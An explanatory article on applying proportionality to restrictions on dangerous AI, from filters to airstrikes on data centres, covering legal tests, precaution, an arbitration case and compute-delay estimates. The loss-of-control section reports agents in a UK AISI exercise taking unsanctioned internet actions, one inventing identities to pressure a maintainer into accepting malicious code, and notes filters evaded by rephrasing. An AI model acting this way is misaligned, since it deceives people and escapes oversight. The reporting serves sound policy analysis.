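# Proportionality in restricting dangerous AI: destruction, bans, regulation and safer design

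## Dangerous AI and the range of possible responses

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can carry out many tasks, such as writing computer code, answering medical questions or operating a web browser. The most capable systems can do serious harm, and governments, companies and researchers disagree about how far to restrict them. Proposals range from filters inside a chatbot to military strikes on data centres, the buildings that house the specialised chips on which AI runs. One way to choose among these proposals is proportionality, the requirement that a restriction serve a legitimate aim, be effective, go no further than needed, and do no more harm than it prevents.

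### How AI systems work and why they have so many uses

An AI system is built around a model, which is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. The weights set the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units. To train the model, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and each time its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little to reduce the error. A later stage refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Running the finished model, as when someone asks it to plan a trip, is called inference, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do it.

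Training and inference both use compute, the computing work that chips perform, which engineers count in operations. The first stage of training a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Many proposals target chips and data centres because few organisations can afford this and most of the chips are kept together in large buildings.

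This concentration is decreasing, though. Developers can now spread training over several sites. They can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and gives it much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them afterward.

The same chips and model weights can be used for good or bad purposes. A model that writes working code can write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers might help someone plan an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent (a system that acts with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. This ability is as useful to engineers repairing flaws as to criminals exploiting them, and it remains uncertain which side will gain more. Almost a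 billion people were using general-purpose AI by early 2026, many of them through the same few models and data centres. Removing a model or data centre therefore affects all its users, including the harmless ones.

### Three dangers

Misuse is the best documented of the dangers driving the debate. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes an intrusion that Google's analysts believe involved no person at any stage. The attackers' system monitored published software patches, inferred the flaw each one fixed, and wrote and launched an attack on it. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google also counted 22 "zero-days" (flaws unknown to the software's maker) that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. The rise is at most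 suggestive evidence about AI, because the automated system targeted flaws that vendors had already patched and the count includes all kinds of attackers.

Biological weapons are the more serious form of misuse, but there is less evidence about it. Models can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. It is hard to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds novices back.

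A second danger is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. More direct evidence came that summer, when an agent from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Then the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that agents in one of its own cybersecurity exercises had begun acting against real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, an agent tried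 to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had opened internet access and switched off the usual filters for the exercise, and it ended every run within an hour of the alarm, so people kept control throughout. It also could not determine to what extent the agent believed the exercise was a fictional test. Still, the agent turned to deception without being instructed to, as a way of completing a hard task. In several cases an alert person stopped it, with no technical barrier as a backup.

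The remaining danger is that one state or company gains overwhelming power, mostly through superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gives the example of a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. A government with such a weapon might dominate its rivals permanently. Even the expectation that a rival would soon have one would give a government a strong motive to race ahead, and careless racing makes loss of control more likely. Private firms do most of the development, so a company could also be the first to gain such power. This worry rests on reasoning about what such systems could do and how states behave under threat, not on any incident comparable to the AISI test.

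The evidence is weakest for the most severe risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that catastrophic and existential risks could have severe consequences, but that real-world exposure is limited and most of the evidence comes from capability tests and expert judgement. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may impose useless or harmful measures if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for proof. The dilemma is harder to resolve for more drastic measures because their effects are harder to reverse. Removing an unnecessary filter, for example, is easier than rebuilding a data centre that was demolished unnecessarily.

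### The 2023 article in TIME

Public argument about the most drastic responses largely dates from March 2023. That month an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI who had worked on the subject since 2001, replied in TIME magazine that the letter asked for far too little.

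Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023) argues that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years or more, and that a failed first attempt would kill everyone, so engineers could not learn from their mistakes as they do with bridges or aircraft. If both premises hold, a six-month pause achieves very little. Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs that would bind governments and armies too. He wanted the largest clusters of chips shut down, a ceiling on training compute that would fall as methods improved, and a record of every advanced chip sold. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

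The airstrike sentence drew much of the attention. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) later explained that he had meant states using conventional weapons to defend a ban already in effect, after diplomacy had failed. He rejected private violence, partly because an attack on one data centre leaves all the others running. On this reading, his main proposal is the ban, with airstrikes as a last resort for enforcing it.

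Yudkowsky also recognized that a ban would have drawbacks. He considered exempting AI trained solely on problems in biology and not on text from the internet, but said he would drop the exemption at once if it complicated the ban. That choice is coherent if one accepts his premises, but to someone who doubts them, losing the medical research is a large sacrifice for a simpler rule.

### Five kinds of response

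Design-based measures are at the mild end of the range. They change the AI system itself, or how people get access to it, to make it less dangerous. They leave the developer free to build and sell, and most users hardly notice them. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, for example, Anthropic built safety classifiers, which detect and block dangerous uses, into the generally available Fable 5, and offered its sibling model, Mythos 5, without them only to invited users doing defensive security work. Users can sometimes get round such filters by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps.

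An institutional measure is a rule or public body that determines what may be built or released and under what conditions. It binds companies that would not restrain themselves, and its severity depends on what the rule requires or the body may order. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, is relatively light. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's original requirements as independent audits, reports of safety incidents and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary with the developer's size.

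Structural measures change how AI is supplied and organised, such as by controlling where chips go and who may hold them. Because every large developer needs chips or similar inputs, these measures can affect projects abroad even when the government imposing them has no authority over the developer. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, issued such a rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China, among other places. The rule also requires licences for shipments to five further countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American firms. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent customers from evading existing export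 limits by renting the chips remotely. Its aim is national security, but a government worried about loss of control over AI could use the same kind of rule.

A halt is a temporary or indefinite ban on developing AI beyond a set level. People can keep using existing systems but go without whatever further development would have brought. The 2023 open letter proposed a short halt, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligent systems.

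Destructive measures disable data centres, chips, networks or models, either permanently or for years. They do not require the owner's cooperation, and a government that later changes its mind cannot simply undo them. Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal is the best known. Others have since suggested that rival states deter one another by threatening sabotage.

Governments can also build resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harmful uses or failures of AI, for example by strengthening power grids and hospitals' computer systems. This does not restrict developers and can be combined with any of the five responses.

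The order from mild to drastic is only rough, as the two parts of Yudkowsky's proposal show. Suppose that a strike disables one data centre, its customers move their work elsewhere, the owner rebuilds within two years, and research everywhere else continues as before. The moratorium would destroy no buildings, but it would indefinitely stop large training runs in every company, university and army in the world. The ban would prevent far more activity, while the strike would be worse in its danger to people in or near the building and its risk of war. Severity also varies among measures of the same kind. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports on a proposal to let the US government shut down or restrict risky models, which is a far heavier power than a duty to file incident reports, although both are institutional measures.

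People who agree about all of this can still reach opposite conclusions because they estimate the danger differently. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people interested in doing good efficiently, one commenter on the TIME article wrote that the plan makes sense for someone who puts the chance of doom under business as usual above 99%. The commenter put it below 20% and, on that estimate, called the plan insane. Anyone who proposes a response, from a filter to an airstrike, has to explain when the danger is great enough, and the evidence for it good enough, to justify moving from a milder response to a more drastic one.

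## What makes a restriction proportionate

Courts face a similar problem when a government limits someone's freedom for the public good, and many use a four-step proportionality test. They check that the aim is legitimate, then consider suitability (whether the measure would work), necessity (whether it goes further than needed) and balancing (whether its harms outweigh its benefits).

*What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality* (Reed, 2026), an Oxford lecture by Lord Reed, the president of the UK Supreme Court, traces the idea back to Aristotle and to Magna Carta, which in 1215 tied the fine for a trivial offence to the seriousness of the offence. German administrative lawyers later built a structured test out of the principle that the state should limit liberty only as far as necessary, and the EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights adopted it. British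 judges now use a version modelled on a Canadian judgment of 1986. In the leading British case, the government had shut an Iranian bank out of London's financial markets because of Iran's nuclear programme, so courts have already applied the test to a restriction meant to prevent a catastrophe.

### What each step can rule out

Few restrictions on AI would fail for lack of a legitimate aim, since preventing mass deaths is plainly important enough. The requirement matters when the stated aim is not the real one. Reed contrasts French and German cases, where the authorities used anti-terrorism laws against people who encouraged terrorism, with Russian and Turkish cases, where they used similar laws to suppress political dissent. A government could likewise claim to ban foreign AI models for safety when it mainly wants to protect a domestic company.

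A measure is suitable if it would do anything to reduce the danger. This is a low bar, but some measures fail to meet it. If a regulator ordered a company to withdraw a model whose weights had been publicly downloadable for a year, the order would burden the company and its customers, but anyone with bad intentions could still use a copy. Judges can also disagree about whether a measure is connected to its aim. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court upheld the government's sanctions on the businessman Eugene Shvidler, imposed after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Lord Leggatt dissented because he found the government's case too weak to establish any rational connection between the sanctions and their purpose (REDRESS, 2025).

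A measure fails the necessity test if a less restrictive one would do the same job, but courts differ on how strictly to read "the same". EU law requires the milder measure to be equally effective. The British test is looser and requires only that the milder measure work "without unacceptably compromising" the objective. Suppose a filter stops 95 of every 100 attempts to get weapons advice from a model, and banning the model stops all 100. The ban passes the EU test because the filter is less effective, and the court must then weigh the five remaining attempts against the ban's drawbacks in the balancing step. Under the British test, a judge who found five attempts tolerable could reject the ban before reaching that step. Drastic measures will often be at least slightly more effective than mild ones, so the stricter EU test excludes less than people tend to expect.

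Much therefore depends on balancing. Reed quotes the Canadian chief justice Beverley McLachlin, who pointed out that the earlier steps all judge a measure against the law's purpose, and only balancing takes full account of how badly the measure hurts people. Without balancing, a government that wanted to eliminate the risk from AI could justify shutting down every computer in the world if nothing milder would eliminate it.

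In Reed's formulation, the importance of the objective counts only to the extent that the measure will contribute to achieving it. So if a ban would lower the chance of a catastrophe such as extinction from 5% to 4%, its defenders can count the value of that one-percentage-point reduction, but not the full value of preventing the catastrophe. The reduction could still be worth a great deal if the catastrophe is large enough.

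A very severe measure can pass the balancing test. In the Shvidler case, the majority accepted that the sanctions had an "obviously very drastic" effect on Shvidler and his family. According to Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler* (2025), the judges still found the policy important enough to justify that effect.

A rule can be proportionate without producing the right result in every case. The European Court of Human Rights allows states to adopt general measures even when these lead to individual hard cases, so a ceiling on training compute would not automatically fail because it stopped some harmless projects. The court gives a state more latitude if its parliament considered such problems carefully, and judges are not supposed to replace the legislature's view with their own. Proportionality does not apply to some protections. The prohibition of torture,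 for example, is absolute, so no benefit can justify torture.

### Two other meanings in war

Proportionality has two further meanings in the ethics and law of war. One applies to the decision to go to war, and requires the threat to be grave enough to justify the destruction that the war as a whole will probably cause, including soldiers' deaths and the danger that other states will join in. The law of self-defence has a related limit: a state may use only as much force as it needs to stop an armed attack and keep it from continuing.

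The other meaning concerns a single attack within a war. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" the attacker anticipates. Commanders have to make this judgement for each attack, regardless of who started the war or why.

Whether a war is proportionate and whether an attack within it is proportionate are separate questions. A state that invades its neighbour over a minor border dispute fights a disproportionate war even if it never harms a civilian. A state that justly resists an invasion still acts disproportionately if it flattens an inhabited village to kill one sniper. A restriction on AI must still pass the four-step test, which also compares the measure with peaceful alternatives. A strike on a data centre might harm very few civilians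 and still be a disproportionate restriction because inspections would have worked equally well.

### Alexy's weight formula

Balancing is the least precise part of the test, and some lawyers have tried to give it more structure. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy, in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, compares it with subsumption, the ordinary step of placing a case under a rule. If the rule bans vehicles from a park and a motorbike is a vehicle, it follows by logic that the rule bans the motorbike. Alexy argues that balancing has a comparable form, which he calls the Weight Formula, except that the conclusion follows by arithmetic.

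Each side of the conflict gets a score, which is the product of three numbers:

score = seriousness of the interference × abstract weight of the interest × reliability of the evidence

Seriousness is how badly the interest would suffer in this case. Abstract weight is how much the interest matters in general, so life ranks above commercial freedom. Both take the value 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). Reliability is 1 when the claim is certain, 1/2 when it is plausible and 1/4 when it is merely not evidently false. Dividing one side's score by the other's gives a result that favours the first side if it is above 1 and the second if it is below 1.

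A legislature might have to decide whether to ban a type of AI model that could help people make biological weapons. Without the ban, the harm to life could be serious (4), life has the highest abstract weight (4), and the harm is plausible but unproven (1/2). The ban would interfere seriously with research and business (4). Those interests have a moderate abstract weight (2), and nobody doubts that the ban would affect them (1).

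| Side | Seriousness | Abstract weight | Reliability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger if there is no ban | 4 | 4 | 1/2 | 8 |
| Loss caused by the ban | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

The scores are equal, so the quotient is 1. In Alexy's theory, rights then neither forbid nor require the ban, so the legislature is free to choose and a court should accept either decision. If new experiments made the danger certain, its score would rise to 16 and the ban would be clearly proportionate. If they made the danger look remote, its score would fall to 4 and the ban would be disproportionate. The result in this example depends on the quality of the evidence, which is also what people in the AI debate disagree about most.

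Critics object that such numbers are falsely precise. No measurement supports giving life twice the abstract weight of research, and the choice of scale can decide the outcome. If seriousness and abstract weight were scored 1, 2, 3 instead of 1, 2, 4, with reliability unchanged, the danger in the example would score 4.5 and the restriction 6, so the ban would fail.

Defenders reply that the numbers represent judgements, such as "this interference is serious", rather than measurements, and that each judgement needs its own argument. The formula shows which judgements a conclusion depends on, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to identify which judgement is wrong. Reed similarly argues that the four-step test can "make value judgments more explicit".

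The reply is convincing as a defence of the formula as a checklist, but much less so as a defence of using it to settle close cases, because the change of scale shows that a close result may be an artefact of the scale. The formula also handles extremes badly. A laboratory accident that kills thousands and the extinction of humanity would both score 4 for seriousness, and a one-in-a-thousand chance cannot score below 1/4 for reliability. A finer scale would extend these limits, but someone would still have to decide how many steps separate the two disasters, and most of the dispute about AI is over that question.

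### Precaution and total bans

Giving uncertain dangers a lower score doesn't settle what a government should do while the evidence is coming in. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) answers this question for risks to the environment and to human, animal and plant health. The principle allows governments to act before scientists have established how large a risk is. But scientists must first identify a potentially harmful effect and evaluate the available data, and the principle applies only if the risk then remains too uncertain to determine. Governments should also take account of a minority scientific view if its holders are credible and reputable. That provision would matter for AI, where experts disagree widely about the gravest risks.

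The Commission says a total ban is not always a proportionate response to a potential risk, but is sometimes "the sole possible response". It gives no formula for telling these cases apart, but says governments should consider less restrictive measures that give equivalent protection, such as tighter controls, reduced exposure, provisional limits or a safer substitute. It also says they should not aim for zero risk, which rarely exists, and should compare the likely short- and long-term consequences of acting and not acting. This comparison should cover more than money and give public health more weight than economic considerations.

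The Commission wants governments to count delayed harm when they judge whether rapid action is proportionate. Some effects appear only ten or twenty years after exposure, or fall on future generations, and by then it is too late to prevent them. Published model weights raise a similar problem, since a government that waits for proof of harm cannot recall them.

The Commission treats precautionary measures as provisional, but ties their duration more to the state of knowledge than to a fixed period. They should stay in place while the evidence is inconclusive and the risk is too high for society to accept, and scientists should keep working to resolve the uncertainty. The 2023 open letter instead proposed a pause of six months, a period that would have passed whether or not anyone had learned how to make the systems safe. An indefinite halt without a research programme or regular reviews could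 continue after the evidence had stopped justifying it.

The Commission also discusses who should have to produce the evidence. Many countries presume that medicines, pesticides and food additives are dangerous until their makers have done the scientific work to show otherwise. A legislature could treat advanced AI the same way. The Commission accepts putting the burden of proof on the maker for particular products but rejects it as a general rule.

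The Commission wants measures to be proportionate to the "chosen level of protection", and it regards the choice of that level as political. A government that tolerates almost no risk can justify a ban much more easily than one that tolerates some, and this test does not show whether the chosen level was sensible. The comparison of costs and benefits partly addresses this problem, but it requires estimates that may not exist when a government is acting on precaution.

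### The sandeel arbitration

A recent dispute between the EU and the UK tested whether a total ban can be proportionate when the evidence for it is uncertain. In March 2024 the UK closed the English waters of the North Sea and all Scottish waters to fishing for sandeel, a small fish that seabirds, marine mammals and larger fish eat. EU vessels held about 97% of the sandeel quota, so nearly all of the cost fell on them. The EU took the UK to arbitration under their post-Brexit trade agreement, arguing that the ban lacked a proper scientific basis, was disproportionate and discriminated against EU vessels.

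Three arbitrators heard the case, with the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague acting as registry. The trade agreement required the UK to "have regard to" the principle of applying proportionate measures, which is a weaker duty than ensuring that the closure was proportionate. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025), the tribunal took this to mean that the government had to identify the relevant benefits and costs and use them in reaching its decision. The arbitrators would review that decision without remaking it or simply deferring to the government.

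The tribunal also explained that a ban can be proportionate even if its costs exceed its benefits, partly because nobody can compare seabird populations with fishing revenue on one scale without making value judgements. But the further the costs exceed the benefits, the more doubtful the ban becomes. The tribunal treated the search for a less restrictive alternative as "a useful tool" rather than a requirement, so its test was softer than the one EU judges would apply to an EU law.

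For English waters, ministers had relied on a forecast that the closure could raise the total mass of seabirds by 7% in around ten years. This benefit had to be weighed against EU vessels' annual sandeel landings, worth £41.2 million, and losses for Danish factories that make fishmeal and fish oil. The tribunal found that the model behind the forecast probably overstated the benefits. It also thought the government might have understated the costs by assuming that boats could catch other fish or go elsewhere, but neither problem was enough to defeat the closure.

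The English decision failed because the government's papers to ministers did not properly address EU vessels' right to full access to UK waters. The trade agreement guaranteed that access during an adjustment period that ran until 30 June 2026, and both sides had wanted the stability this would bring. The papers also contained no analysis of why the closure was too urgent to wait. The tribunal concluded that such an important omission had distorted the whole exercise.

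The Scottish decision was equally drastic for Scottish waters, but it was found proportionate. Scottish officials had recorded the EU's right of access and cited the many seabird deaths from avian influenza in 2022 to explain the urgency. They estimated that the decision would cost the EU industry £3.1 million to £4.0 million a year. They had also considered closing only part of the area and concluded that this would not meet their aims, and there was evidence that fishing boats move to the edge of a closed zone.

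The arbitrators in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *PCA Case No. 2024-45* (2025) were unanimous. They dismissed the complaints about the science and about discrimination, and upheld the Scottish closure. They found that the English closure breached both the duty to have regard to proportionality and the EU's right of access, and ordered the UK to bring itself into compliance.

The UK Government's *Response to arbitration tribunal final report* described the fault as a procedural error and said that the UK had no legal obligation to reopen the fishery. In advice of 13 May, officials reassessed the closure, weighing the EU's right of access and a worst-case loss of about £30 million a year in revenue against the decline of seabirds and the continuing outbreak of avian influenza (UK Government, 2025). Ministers decided on 19 May to keep English waters closed. On the same day, the UK and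 the EU agreed on a new period of access lasting until 2038, so officials repeated the assessment and explained in June that the new agreement did not change the result (UK Government, 2025).

The procedure seems to have been more than a formality, even though the fishery was closed both before and after the case. The government had to consider a harm it had ignored, and the Scottish decision had shown that a careful government could satisfy the tribunal at the first attempt. If a court reviewed a halt to AI development in the same way, it would not reject the halt just because forecasts were uncertain, but it might do so if the government had failed to consider a major harm, such as delays to medical research. The comparison is limited because the duty in the trade agreement was unusually weak and a government can easily reverse a mistaken closure of a fishery.

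### Proportionate testing under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has since August 2025 required companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. EU law also obliges the regulator to keep its demands proportionate, so it has to work out how much testing it may require. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) take up this problem in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, which follows a series of workshops held by the European AI Office, where several of them work.

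An evaluation is suitable if it provides at least a minimum of useful information about the risk. This depends partly on whether the test resembles real conditions, can detect changes in a model's performance, relates to the specific danger, and meets scientific standards of measurement. A test that every leading model passes easily gives little information about which of them is more dangerous.

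To test necessity, the regulator compares how informative and how burdensome different evaluations are. Burden includes the money, computing and staff time a test takes, and how far it intrudes on the company, for instance by requiring access to sensitive parts of a model. An evaluation is unnecessary if another one is at least as informative and less burdensome. Several evaluations can pass this test, because a rough one may be less burdensome while a thorough one is more informative. In the balancing step, the regulator chooses among the remaining evaluations by considering how dangerous the model appears to be, how confident the regulator is in that estimate, and how large the company is.

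The same reasoning applies to the wider range of responses to AI. A filter, a licence and a ban might all pass the necessity step, because each could be the least restrictive way to reach its own level of safety. That step would rule out only needlessly restrictive options, such as a ban that achieved no more safety than a licence. Deciding how much safety to seek, and what to give up for it, would still require balancing.

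Mougan and colleagues illustrate the method by comparing three existing tests for the danger that someone uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in public software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and gives the model strong hints, including which parts of the code contain flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but passing is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is closer to the way security experts work but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to cost the most. A regulator could require the cheap test first and move on to the others only if the results or other signs suggested a higher risk.

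This tiered approach also reconciles proportionality with precaution. Evaluators move on to more demanding tests until they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk, so uncertainty justifies further testing, and a clear failure on an easy task can end the process early. How much confidence is enough is still a judgement. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that good methods do not yet exist for deciding when two evaluations are equally effective or for weighing the information a test provides against the burden it imposes. Their case study ranks the tests by description, without measured scores.

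Testing is also a comparatively easy case for proportionality. An excessive test wastes money and time, but the regulator can drop it the following year. The regulator can also run a cheap test before an expensive one, because the model stays under the company's control in the meantime. Escalating step by step is harder to defend if the danger could become irreversible between steps, as it would if the company published the model's weights before the expensive test was complete.

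## Whether destroying infrastructure would remove the danger

Whether a destructive measure is suitable, and how much of the danger it would remove, depends mostly on timing. Before anyone has trained a dangerous model, destroying chips can delay the training. Once a model exists, destroying the site that holds its weights might eliminate it if they are stored only there. After copies have spread, destroying infrastructure may not be enough, whatever the targets.

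Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from MIRI, counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly, do much of the work of building a successor that could, or be modified to do either. Barnett does not think existing systems are dangerous in this sense.

### Before anyone has trained the model

At this stage, an attack on large data centres could stop a training run that no smaller facility could take over. Training a model takes far more chips than running it. By Barnett's figures, a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few.

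The developer would still have its methods after the attack, and most of its researchers if they worked elsewhere. It could rebuild. Even if it lost most of its chips and never replaced them, it could eventually train the same model on the rest, because better algorithms and training data keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability.

The length of the wait follows from two numbers. Suppose that the compute needed for the model falls by a factor of g each year, and that the attack leaves a fraction r of the project's compute. After t years the requirement is 1/gᵗ of what it was, so the project can train the model once gᵗ = 1/r. Taking logarithms gives

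delay in years = ln(1/r) / ln g

If the attack destroys 90% of the compute, r is 1/10 and the delay is ln 10 / ln g. If g is 3, a model that needs 100,000 chips on the day of the attack needs about 33,000 a year later and 11,000 after two years. After 2.1 years it needs 10,000, the number that survived. The delay is 1.3 years if g is 6 and about seven months if g is 60.

The delay grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which an attack reduces compute. Destroying 99% of the compute instead of 90% doubles the delay, but the attacker has to find and destroy nine tenths of the compute that the smaller attack would leave.

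### How fast the compute requirement falls

Nobody knows g precisely. The standard figure used to be about 3, from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated 6 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They used the results of 38 benchmarks (standard tests) to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta had used the same methods and data but different amounts of compute, so the scores showed how much ability extra compute adds.

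On Ho and colleagues' scale, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points on average. Among the leading models, better methods and data added 0.297 points a year at constant compute. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives about 1.77, and raising e to that power gives a g of roughly 6. This estimate is weak because the 0.168 comes from only twelve models. One Llama family alone implies a g of 4 and another implies 20, and Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50. If g is 1, methods do not improve at all, and a project that could not rebuild would never recover.

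MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures, based on models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, the analysis tracks the least compute any model had needed to reach it and how that amount fell over time. The median fall across levels is 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights is 60-fold. These figures describe how little compute later developers needed to match a level someone else had already reached, often with the leader's published methods or outputs to learn from, so they apply better to a rival catching up than to a project trying to be first.

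Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. The article acknowledges that the evidence is poor, because developers often keep their training compute secret, benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and models can do well on tests without being as good at real work.

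| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Origin of the estimate | Delay after losing 50% | After losing 90% | After losing 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2024 study | 0.6 years | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 0.4 years | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 0.3 years | 1.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 60 | MIRI, upper figure | 0.2 years | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

The table assumes that the project never rebuilds. In practice it would try to, and chips provide about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If the project could expand its compute at that pace from the tenth that survived, then with g at 6 it could train the model after about nine months instead of fifteen. A worldwide shortage of chips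 after a large attack would make that pace hard to reach.

A project could also shorten the delay by running its surviving chips for longer. If it had planned a three-month run and lost 90% of its chips, and g were 3, it would finish soonest by waiting about eleven months for better methods and then training for another eleven. It would then finish about 1.6 years later than planned, compared with 2.1 in the table.

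Losing compute might also slow the improvement in methods, which would lengthen the delay. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the amount of compute. One was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In the experiments, a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times the compute. A project cut to a tenth of its compute would therefore lose some of the benefit. However, the experiments were tiny by current standards, and the paper extrapolates from them across five orders of magnitude.

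Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the speed of progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. With the same staff and a tenth of the compute, progress would continue at about 35% of its former speed. If the whole field slowed this much, the delay at g = 6 would be 3.6 years instead of 1.3.

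An attack on only one developer or country would not set back the whole field. Laboratories elsewhere would keep working, and their published methods would help the victim recover. The longer delays would therefore generally require destroying most of the world's AI compute.

The growing use of AI in AI research makes any forecast of g less certain. Tadepalli reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, estimated that research at Anthropic sped up over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that the share is below half after accounting for the extra compute Anthropic would have bought to supply its faster researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily settle the question.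 If AI does push g up, an attack would cause a shorter delay. But an attack would also remove some of the AI systems doing the research, since they run on chips too.

### After training, while the weights are in one place

In theory, a destructive measure would work best while every copy of a dangerous model's weights was in one building, because destroying the building would destroy the model. The developer would then have to train it again, probably faster than the first time, because the method had already worked.

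It is hard to know that every copy is there. Ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips, and developers save intermediate versions as they go. The weights of the largest openly available models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A developer could erase every copy and still have no way to prove it to another government. An attacker would know even less, since the developer would not be cooperating and the attack might destroy the records showing where copies had gone.

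Before a model is trained, an attack that destroys 90% of the target has a proportionate effect. Once the weights exist, missing a single copy can undo most of the effect, because a few chips are enough to run it. If ten copies exist in different places and the attacker has an independent 90% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all ten is only about 35%.

Destroying the large data centres would still limit how many instances of a surviving model could run at once. That limit matters if the danger depends on running many instances, as with a model that speeds up AI research by doing the work of thousands of people, but much less if a single instance could give someone instructions for a biological weapon.

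### After copies have spread

Thousands of people may download a model once its weights are public. Barnett thinks a catastrophically dangerous model could very probably run on a cluster too small for any government to monitor, so stopping people from using it could become effectively impossible. Bombing large data centres would do little to stop them, and it would take computing power away from everyone else, including people working on defences.

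The situation could be worse if the model spread by itself. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has studied how governments might respond to an AI that acts outside human control. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that containment may fail if such an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

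In *Infinite Potential* (2025), Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues report on four runs of an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so widely. They also favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so a government that guessed wrong could attack an unrelated target.

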